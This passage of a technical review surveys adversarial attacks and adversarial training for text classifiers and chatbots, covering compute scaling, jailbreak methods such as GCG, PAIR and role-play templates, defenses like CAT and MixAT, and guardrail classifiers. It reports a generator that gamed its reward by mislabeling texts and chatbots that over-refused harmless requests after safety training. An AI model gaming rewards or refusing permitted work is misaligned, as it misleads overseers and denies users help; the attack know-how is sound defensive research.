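where *a* and *b* depend on the model, task and attack. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the odds by 10^*a*. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If *a* = 1, ten times the compute raises the success rate to about 9%, and a hundred times raises it to about 50%. If *a* = 0.5, a hundred times the compute raises it only to 9%.

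Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because the attacker has to run the model. To separate this effect from robustness, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute used in the model's original training. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack, and *a* was often smaller for them. But model size hardly affected *a* for GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and *a* increased with model size for BEAST on Spam.

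### Adversarial training in rounds

Howe and colleagues then trained the Pythia classifiers, and Qwen2.5 classifiers with up to seven billion parameters, against the attacks. Their procedure falls between offline augmentation and attacking every batch:

1. Start with the fine-tuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked texts.
2. Attack training texts using the current model, and add 200 attacked texts with their correct labels to the pool.
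3. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and the 20,000 clean texts. At most 80% may be attacked texts.
4. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.
5. Return to step 2 with a slightly stronger attack.

The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones, and by the fourth, 80% of the texts are attacked. After that, the program favors attacked texts that are recent or have a high loss. The attack increases from 8 to 64 iterations of GCG during training because later models would resist the weaker version almost every time, leaving little to learn from.

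On several tasks, attack success rates fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training. Tests of these early rounds used 128 iterations of GCG, twice the maximum used in training. Further rounds lowered the rate below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

For Pythia on Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of the original training compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original compute, an attack with the same budget succeeded less than 10% of the time.

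### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned from fewer attacked texts. Howe and colleagues call this sample efficiency. But larger models were less compute-efficient, because they needed more arithmetic operations to reach the same level.

Processing *D* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*ND* operations for the forward pass and 4*ND* for the backward pass, so the compute for each round grows in proportion to the model's size. If a model with 100 million parameters needs 20 rounds and one with a billion needs five, the larger model uses a quarter of the attacked texts but 2.5 times the total compute, because each of its rounds takes ten times as much.

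Whether sample efficiency or compute efficiency matters more depends on where the adversarial examples come from. If people have to write them, as contractors did in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, examples are scarce and a larger model gains more from each one. If a program can generate as many as the developer wants, a smaller model gains more robustness for the same compute.

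It is less clear whether larger models also end up more robust. In their earlier report, Howe and colleagues found that larger models settled at lower attack success rates after 30 rounds, but noted that small models might catch up given the same compute. In the final experiments, the smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five. Since the largest has about 1,500 times as many parameters, it still received roughly a hundred times as much compute. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates, and those that started with an advantage kept it without widening it.

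### When the attack changes

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers against attacks that differed from the training attack.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | GCG at the end, twice the iterations | Robustness carried over at all sizes |
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Robustness carried over at all sizes |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
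| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No model was reliably robust |
| RandomToken at the end | GCG at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones |

The best evidence that size improves transfer comes from Pythia on Spam, in tests where the added tokens were moved a little way into the text. Small models were less robust to this change than large ones, even though they had trained for more rounds and on more attacked texts. Qwen2.5 showed a similar difference on Harmless, where the smallest model's robustness did not transfer, but on Spam robustness transferred at all sizes.

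A classifier could resist the attack used in training by learning to ignore strange tokens at the end of a text. That rule might still work when the tokens are near the end, but not when they are at the beginning. Pythia's design probably makes it even harder for the defense to transfer to the front. Each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so tokens added at the end leave earlier vectors unchanged, while tokens added at the front can change every vector that follows. Because of the same property, the attack at the front took so much computation that Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed.

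The RandomToken result favors small models, but it may partly reflect the training schedule. With this attack, which takes little compute, the smallest model trained for 250 rounds and the largest for five, so the smallest had 50 times as many attacked texts to learn from. Howe and colleagues offer another explanation. Small models start near 100% attack success, so learning something simple about strange endings helps them, while larger models that already resist about half the attacks need to learn something more sophisticated. The earlier report had found the opposite, with clear transfer from RandomToken to GCG only in larger models. It used a different schedule and models of up to about a billion parameters, so the effect of size on this kind of transfer remains uncertain.

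### The offense-defense slope

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by searching for longer. To measure who gains more from extra compute, Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker must spend on a text for a 2% chance of success, after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

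*A* = *c* · *D*^*s*

Here *A* is the attacker's compute, *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training, *c* is a constant for the model, and *s* is the slope of the line. Doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2^*s*. If *s* were 1, *A* would grow in proportion to *D*.

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their compute. At that slope, the defender must use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs, and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold. The slope was even lower when the attacker used an attack or a position that was not included in training.

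The slope does not show which side uses more compute in total. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), a coauthor of the paper, said that defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. The talk described the two as growing in proportion, while the later paper reports slopes below 1. But the defender trains the model once, whereas the attacker in these experiments uses compute on every text. If training takes 10,000 times as much compute as one attack, the attacker's total matches the defender's after 10,000 attempts. At a 2% success rate, those attempts would produce about 200 errors.

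The balance between attacker and defender also depends on the training method. Howe and colleagues point out that finding training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute, and that shifting vectors inside the network, as Casper and colleagues did, might give the defender more robustness for each increase in training compute.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about larger models. They found that the lines moved in the defender's favor as models grew, and they predict that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. A larger model can have a slope below 1 and still be harder to attack at a given level of training, because its whole line is higher on the graph.

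This prediction goes well beyond the measurements. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue. The largest models matter most for estimating that trend, but they had only five rounds of training. A bug also made the program underestimate the attack compute for the 11.6-billion-parameter model on Spam, and Howe and colleagues corrected one of their graphs by hand. Larger models may also attract more determined attackers, since there is more to gain from fooling them.

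The trend could also differ for other attacks. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 chatbots comply with harmful requests half the time. These models generate text instead of labels and had ordinary safety training, so the comparison with classifiers is indirect.

| Attack | Compute, 0.5B model | Compute, 7B model | Success in ten steps, 0.5B | Success in ten steps, 7B |
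|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Compute is measured in trillions of operations. GCG needed 20 times as much compute on a model about 15 times as large, so most of the increase could come from running a larger model. Templates, such as instructions to play a role, needed only 2.8 times as much. Their success rate also barely fell, so an attacker who could use either method would gain little from GCG, and the model's greater size would hardly hinder them.

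### Why robustness might need extra capacity

Image researchers have long suspected that a robust classifier has to be larger than an ordinary one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric reason. A straight line may separate two groups of points while passing very close to some of them. If each point is the center of a box containing all its permitted alterations, the line cuts through some of the boxes. The classifier then needs a more complicated boundary that bends around the boxes, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

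They tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small CNN for handwritten digits. The smallest networks could learn the task with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked images fell. Slim and colleagues' text classifiers collapsed in the same way, but the permitted shifts were probably too large. Howe and colleagues' smallest Pythia model did not collapse, so resisting ten added tokens seems to require much less capacity than resisting changes to every pixel.

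Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the idea about capacity into a theorem. Suppose a model with *p* parameters learns from *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers, and some of the labels are noisy. If the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√( *nd* / *p* )

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, a model with 10,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Bringing this limit down to 1 takes *nd*, or a million, parameters. So fitting the data smoothly can take *d* times as many parameters as merely fitting it.

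The proof relies on an assumption called isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The argument has three main steps:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* and assign random labels to the examples. Because the function is almost constant, the chance that it fits all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).
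2. If the model can represent *N* different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most *N* times as large, or exp(log *N* − *nd*/*L*²).
3. For a model with *p* parameters, log *N* is roughly proportional to *p*. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula above.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a large image collection, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. Robust models at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

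### What the theory implies for text

A similar estimate for text is hard to justify. BERT-base represents a 200-token review with about 150,000 numbers. For 20,000 reviews, *nd* is about three billion, or 28 times BERT-base's parameter count, but this does not show that BERT is too small to be robust.

The estimate depends on the true dimension of the data, which may be far smaller than the number of coordinates. It also assumes isoperimetry, which nobody has shown for text, and the required number of parameters changes without it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples may be enough. BERT-base has 5,500 parameters for each of the 20,000 reviews.

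The theorem also concerns a stricter kind of robustness than a text classifier needs. A small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of every shift of the input vectors, including shifts that no real text could produce. The theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid its conclusion.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, removed one obstacle to applying the theory to transformers, whose attention generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. They measured robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. A classifier that fits noisy data and keeps this distance large again needs about *nd* parameters. But their proof of this result still assumes isoperimetry, as well as a connected input space, in which one can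 move gradually from any input to any other. Texts are separate points, so the assumption holds at best for the space of embeddings. Their experiments used images and synthetic data but no text, and they leave open whether extra parameters are sufficient for robustness as well as necessary. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) does derive a benefit from capacity, but for linear models that learn from examples in their input.

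Evidence from text is consistent with a trade-off between robustness and fit, but does not show that size resolves it. The CNN that Jia and colleagues trained with IBP was robust but fit even its own training reviews poorly. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only small models that are both robust and a close fit to their training data. Making the CNN deeper or wider did not help, although it should have if capacity had been the main obstacle.

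## Why most studies use small models

Most studies of complete defenses for text have used BERT-base or a smaller model, and this changed little between 2018 and 2026. Howe and colleagues are an exception, having attacked classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters. In the table, a dash marks a small network built for the study, with no standard size.

| Year | Study | Model | Parameters | Main datasets | Defense |
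|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Character-level CNN and LSTM | – | AG News | Training on character flips |
| 2019 | Jia and colleagues | Bag of words, CNN, LSTM | – | IMDB, SNLI | IBP |
| 2020 | Jones and colleagues | BERT-base | 110 million | Six GLUE tasks | Shared codes for misspellings |
| 2021 | Ivgi and Berant | BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | 110 and 355 million | SST-2, IMDB, BoolQ | Online word substitution |
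| 2021 | Li and colleagues | BERT-base | 110 million | AG News, IMDB | Eleven defenses compared |
| 2022 | Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | 110 million | SST-2, AG News, IMDB | Information bottleneck |
| 2024 | Li, Zhou and colleagues | BERT-base with an extra layer | About 110 million | AG News, IMDB | Noise removal |
| 2025 | Wang and Lin | BERT to BGE-M3 | 110 to 567 million | SST-2 and five others | High-temperature training |
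| 2025 | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Character-level CNN | – | AG News, SST-2, IMDB, Fake-News | Lipschitz limit |
| 2026 | Bouri and colleagues | LSTM, CNN | 0.19 and 0.46 million | IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | Slope and curvature penalties |
| 2026 | *Evasion Attacks* | DistilBERT | 66 million | SMS Spam Collection | Fixed clean-up of the text |

The LSTM that Bouri and colleagues used in June 2026 has a hidden size of 64, so it keeps a running summary of 64 numbers in each reading direction. Four gates update each number using the 300 numbers of the current word's vector, the 64 of the previous summary and a constant. That makes 2 × 4 × 64 × (300 + 64 + 1), or about 187,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. BERT-base has almost 600 times as many.

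Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer presented *Evasion Attacks* in March 2026 and posted it online in October. They chose DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, because it suits small teaching experiments. It labeled 98.75% of the test messages correctly, and preset changes to a few spam messages never made it accept one it had previously caught. This is weak evidence of robustness, because no program searched for more damaging changes. The classifier also missed one spam message in its original form, caught it after some characters were changed, and missed it again because of the step that cleaned up the text.

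### What it costs to attack during training

The usual explanation for small models is that adversarial training takes too much computation. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on detecting altered texts, states that it takes several times as long as ordinary training and calls this unacceptable where resources are scarce. An MIT thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, likewise cites the inefficiency of many attacks. The amount of computation depends mostly on whether the training program shifts vectors or rewrites words.

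Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per text. PGD with *K* steps needs *K* such pairs to find the shift and one more to update the model, so training takes

*K* + 1

times as long. FreeLB also uses the pairs from the search to update the model, which brings the factor down to *K*. With five steps, PGD should take six times as long as ordinary training, and Wang and Lin measured 6.3 times. The rule is only rough, since Altinisik and colleagues' three-step version merely doubled the training time. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT on IMDB took them 79 minutes. By this rule, even thirty steps of FreeLB would take about 40 hours.

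An attack that rewrites words needs a forward pass for each of its *Q* queries. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step is worth three forward passes. If the model trains on both the original and the altered text, the cost relative to ordinary training is

(*Q* + 3 + 3) / 3 = *Q*/3 + 2

In Li and Qiu's tests, TextFooler submitted an average of 1,134 texts to BERT per IMDB review, which multiplies the 79 minutes by 380, to 500 hours, or three weeks. Yoo and Qi's timings give a similar figure. At 17,268 seconds per 1,000 reviews, attacking all 25,000 training reviews takes 120 hours, and doing so in each of four passes through the data takes 480 hours.

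A2T, a faster attack, cuts training time to about 33 hours if it alters only a fifth of the reviews in each pass. Altinisik and colleagues' training with A2T took 27 hours.

Running many different attacks takes longer still. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 20 attack variants against a DistilBERT classifier of toxic comments. The attacks took 29.9 hours on the toxic comments in the test set and 405.7 hours on the harmless ones. The training set is eight times as large, so attacking all of it once at the same rate would take about 145 days.

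A model with seven billion parameters needs about 64 times as much computation per pass as BERT-base. On the same hardware, the three weeks of training with TextFooler would become more than three years. The computation required explains well why there is a lack of large classifiers trained on freshly rewritten text. It explains less well the lack of large classifiers trained on shifted vectors, and it does not explain the use of an LSTM with 187,000 parameters.

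### Proofs that fit only some networks

Shen and colleagues write that certified training takes too long for complex models, and that interval bound propagation (IBP) performed "catastrophically" on large pre-trained ones. IBP's intervals get looser as models get deeper, which is probably a bigger obstacle than training time, since Jia and colleagues' IBP training took only two to four times as long as ordinary training.

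Other proofs need a formula for each kind of layer. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues had to work out the output's curvature for six kinds of input pairs, formed from the current word, the previous summary and the memory cell. Their CNN needed a separate formula, and attention would need another. They list this dependence on architecture as a limitation.

Voting over altered copies of a text works with any network, but a larger model needs more computation for each copy. CISS took 1.7 seconds to certify a review with BERT. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it would take almost two minutes per review, and certifying the IMDB test set would take about a month instead of 12 hours.

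### Closed models and inherited tests

Adversarial training changes a model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot apply it to a model they can use only through a company's service. The *TaeBench* experiments included two such systems, OpenAI's moderation service and NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues could measure how many altered toxic comments these systems missed (21.7% and 8.9%, respectively, on one dataset), but they retrained only DistilBERT and detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier.

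This explains why nobody outside the companies has retrained their models, but not why so many researchers use BERT. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and retrain open models such as Qwen2.5, which has versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Habit and the need for comparison probably matter more. A paper that proposes a defense has to show that the defense beats earlier ones, which is easiest with the same models, datasets and attack rules. Zhu and colleagues followed two earlier papers in testing on IMDB and SST-2. Bouri and colleagues reused an existing rule for synonym sets, which allows up to eight neighbors within a fixed distance, and compared their networks with published results for the same types of model. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain why their LSTM was so small, because they ran their experiments on an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processor, a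 type of chip that other groups use to fine-tune models with seven billion parameters.

### From labels to open-ended answers

Researchers who use large models mostly study whether an attacker can make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Success is harder to define there than in classification, where a film review has one correct label. A harmful request has an unlimited number of harmful answers, and *MixAT* points out that making one of them less likely is therefore not enough.

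A common training loss for this task has three parts:

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*) − log *p*(*y*_u | *x*_u)

Here *x* + *δ* is a harmful request after an attack, *y* is a safe answer such as a refusal, and *ŷ* is a harmful answer. The first term makes the safe answer more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model to give a good answer *y*_u to an ordinary request *x*_u. Without the third term, a model can learn to refuse every request and would still count as perfectly robust.

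Researchers need only the correct labels to train and test a classifier. For a chatbot, a person or another model has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. Researchers also have to check separately that the chatbot remains useful. These figures are not comparable with a classifier's accuracy under attack, so most work on large models does not continue the older experiments at a larger scale.

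### Is adversarial training infeasible for large language models?

Recent papers often describe the computation that adversarial training requires as a barrier. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) calls adversarial training "often impractical" for large language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also emphasize the computation it takes. But all three are referring to training against attacks that search for tokens, and all three describe training on shifted embeddings as an alternative that needs much less computation.

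*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the training time of two methods on Mistral-7B with one A100 processor. R2D2, an earlier method, trains chatbots on token strings found by GCG. The paper's own method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attacked text | 2,565 | 10 |
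| Backward passes per attacked text | 5 | 10 |
| Texts per update | 256 | 64 |
| Time per update | 1,567.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

If forward and backward passes count equally, an attack in R2D2 takes 128.5 times as many passes as one in CAT. The timings give a similar ratio of about 122, with 6.1 seconds per text for R2D2 and 0.05 for CAT. The paper's headline figure of 299 times compares R2D2's whole training run with that of CAPO, a variant of CAT with fewer updates. The paper lists a total of 234,000 passes for CAT, but the numbers of updates and texts it reports give about a million. R2D2's whole run therefore takes at most about 166 times as many passes as CAT's.

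Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chatbots with two to seven billion parameters. To further reduce the computing resources needed, they stored the parameters at low precision and used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Training on shifted embeddings, which correspond to no real text, also helped the models resist attacks made of real text. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to get past another, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% when it was trained with R2D2. When the researchers repeated CAPO training on the two-billion-parameter Gemma without shifting the embeddings, the model became no more robust, so the shifts were necessary.

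However, PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models after CAT. The researchers lacked the computing power to try models of around 70 billion parameters.

*MixAT* addresses some of the gaps by combining the two kinds of attack. It first paraphrases a harmful request and then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings, so training covers

{ *x*′ + *δ* : *x*′ is a paraphrase of *x* and ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* }

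The next table gives each training run's estimated cost, the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded, and the share of 250 harmless requests the model still answered.

| Model and training | Cost | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defense | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
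| Zephyr-7B, CAT | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT with some GCG | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no defense | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT | $113 | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT | $53 | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model with MixAT took five and a quarter hours on two H200 processors. Even R2D2, the method that gave this kind of training its reputation for being expensive, took 16 hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $200. But these runs made only 300 to 2,000 updates, and training a classifier on hundreds of thousands of messages could cost much more.

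The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem than the financial cost. After MixAT, the 32-billion-parameter model refused more than half of the 250 harmless requests in a test designed to expose excessive refusals, though it answered 90% of 40 simpler ones. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%, so the damage may not show up in exam scores.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that researchers often give models exam questions without chat formatting, though a model may refuse far more often when that formatting is present. They also noticed that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands.

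At least one lesson from smaller classifiers also held for these chatbots. Ivgi and Berant had found with BERT that adversarial training worked better when attacks were generated during training than when they were all prepared in advance. *MixAT* reports that preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of repeating them during training, roughly doubled the share of requests with a successful attack. The share rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B. The 12.5% figure differs from the 15.0% in the table by a single request.

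Other methods also save computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites evidence that training on short added strings protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* describes a detector trained on feature vectors shifted by a single gradient step instead of on paraphrases from a language model. By the *K* + 1 rule, one step only doubles the number of passes.

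So adversarial training is infeasible when it repeats a long token search for every text in a large training set, but not in general. Howe and colleagues trained an 11.6-billion-parameter classifier against GCG, although only for five rounds. Training on shifted embeddings should be simpler for a large classifier than for a chatbot, because the classifier needs no model answers or judge.

### Small classifiers in use

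Small classifiers are convenient for researchers and also practical for deployment, since a filter that checks every message to a chatbot has to be fast and cheap to run. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple first tested whether a larger model would be worth the delay. On WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, a 300-million-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for Mistral-7B. The small model was also slightly ahead on ToxicChat, a second collection, so they continued with it.

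Their adversarial training differs from the methods described so far, because it generates new texts instead of altering existing ones:

1. Train the classifier and compute its loss on every training text.
2. Discard the 20% of texts with the highest loss, which are likely to include many wrong labels, and keep those of the rest that have an above-average loss.
3. Fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter language model on these difficult texts.
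4. Generate 10,000 new labeled texts with it and train the classifier on them.

The F1 score rose by 0.02 to 0.035 on three test collections but fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on ToxicChat. Ilin and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator directly for texts the classifier got wrong. The gains were no larger, because the generator learned to mislabel its texts, marking unsafe ones as "safe" and safe ones as "unsafe". All these results come from fixed test collections, so they measure how well the classifier handles difficult requests, but not how well it would withstand a new search for its mistakes.

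The *TaeBench* experiments are closer to the older research on altered text. Zhu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services produced 936,742 altered comments with 25 attack variants. They kept 264,672 after removing duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic. They then retrained two classifiers with altered comments added to the training data. The table gives the share of altered toxic comments each classifier missed, followed by the share of altered harmless comments it wrongly flagged.

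| Altered comments added | DistilBERT | detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% / 56.4% | 54.3% / 1.6% |
| Toxic only | 14.6% / 75.1% | 23.3% / 23.0% |
| Toxic and harmless, balanced | 16.3% / 53.0% | 22.9% / 4.0% |

Training on altered toxic comments alone greatly reduced the misses but caused many more false alarms on altered harmless comments. The classifiers had apparently learned to treat the alterations as a sign of toxicity. Salman and colleagues' spam classifier may have had the same problem. Adding an equal number of altered harmless comments to the training data removed nearly all the extra false alarms.

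The careful filtering made less difference. When retrained on the same number of unfiltered comments, the classifiers missed 16.6% and 22.9%. The test comments came from the same set of attack variants as the training comments, although the paper describes the test attacks as unseen. Nobody ran new attacks against the retrained classifiers, so the reported miss rates are probably too low.

Meta has released small classifiers that use related ideas. Its *Prompt Guard* page offers two, with 22 and 86 million parameters, that detect attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions or safety rules. According to the model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the training data include attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. This resembles offline augmentation spread over successive releases. Meta also redesigned the input stage by modifying the tokenizer to resist broken-up words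 and added spaces. The Hugging Face page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists almost 4.5 million downloads, which suggests wide use, although one user or program can download a model many times.

Other developers have not gone as far. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation model with eight billion parameters, lists adversarial training as future work. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft method in which language models find the offending part of a text and rewrite it to comply with the rules. The rewritten text gets a new label, whereas adversarial training changes the text but keeps the label. The method teaches the classifier which words make a text unacceptable, and this may help it ignore harmless words that violators add as camouflage.

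The moderation model in *AprielGuard* is more than 20 times the size of BERT-large, but the classifiers that the Apple, Amazon and Meta teams trained are all smaller than BERT-large. Findings from small models therefore apply to them without extrapolation in size. A developer retraining one of these classifiers can expect training on a fixed set of altered texts to protect it less well than training on fresh attacks, and should test it on attacks left out of training and on altered harmless texts. Results for synonym swaps are less directly relevant to a classifier such as Prompt Guard, whose attackers can write a whole new message or hide an instruction in a long document.
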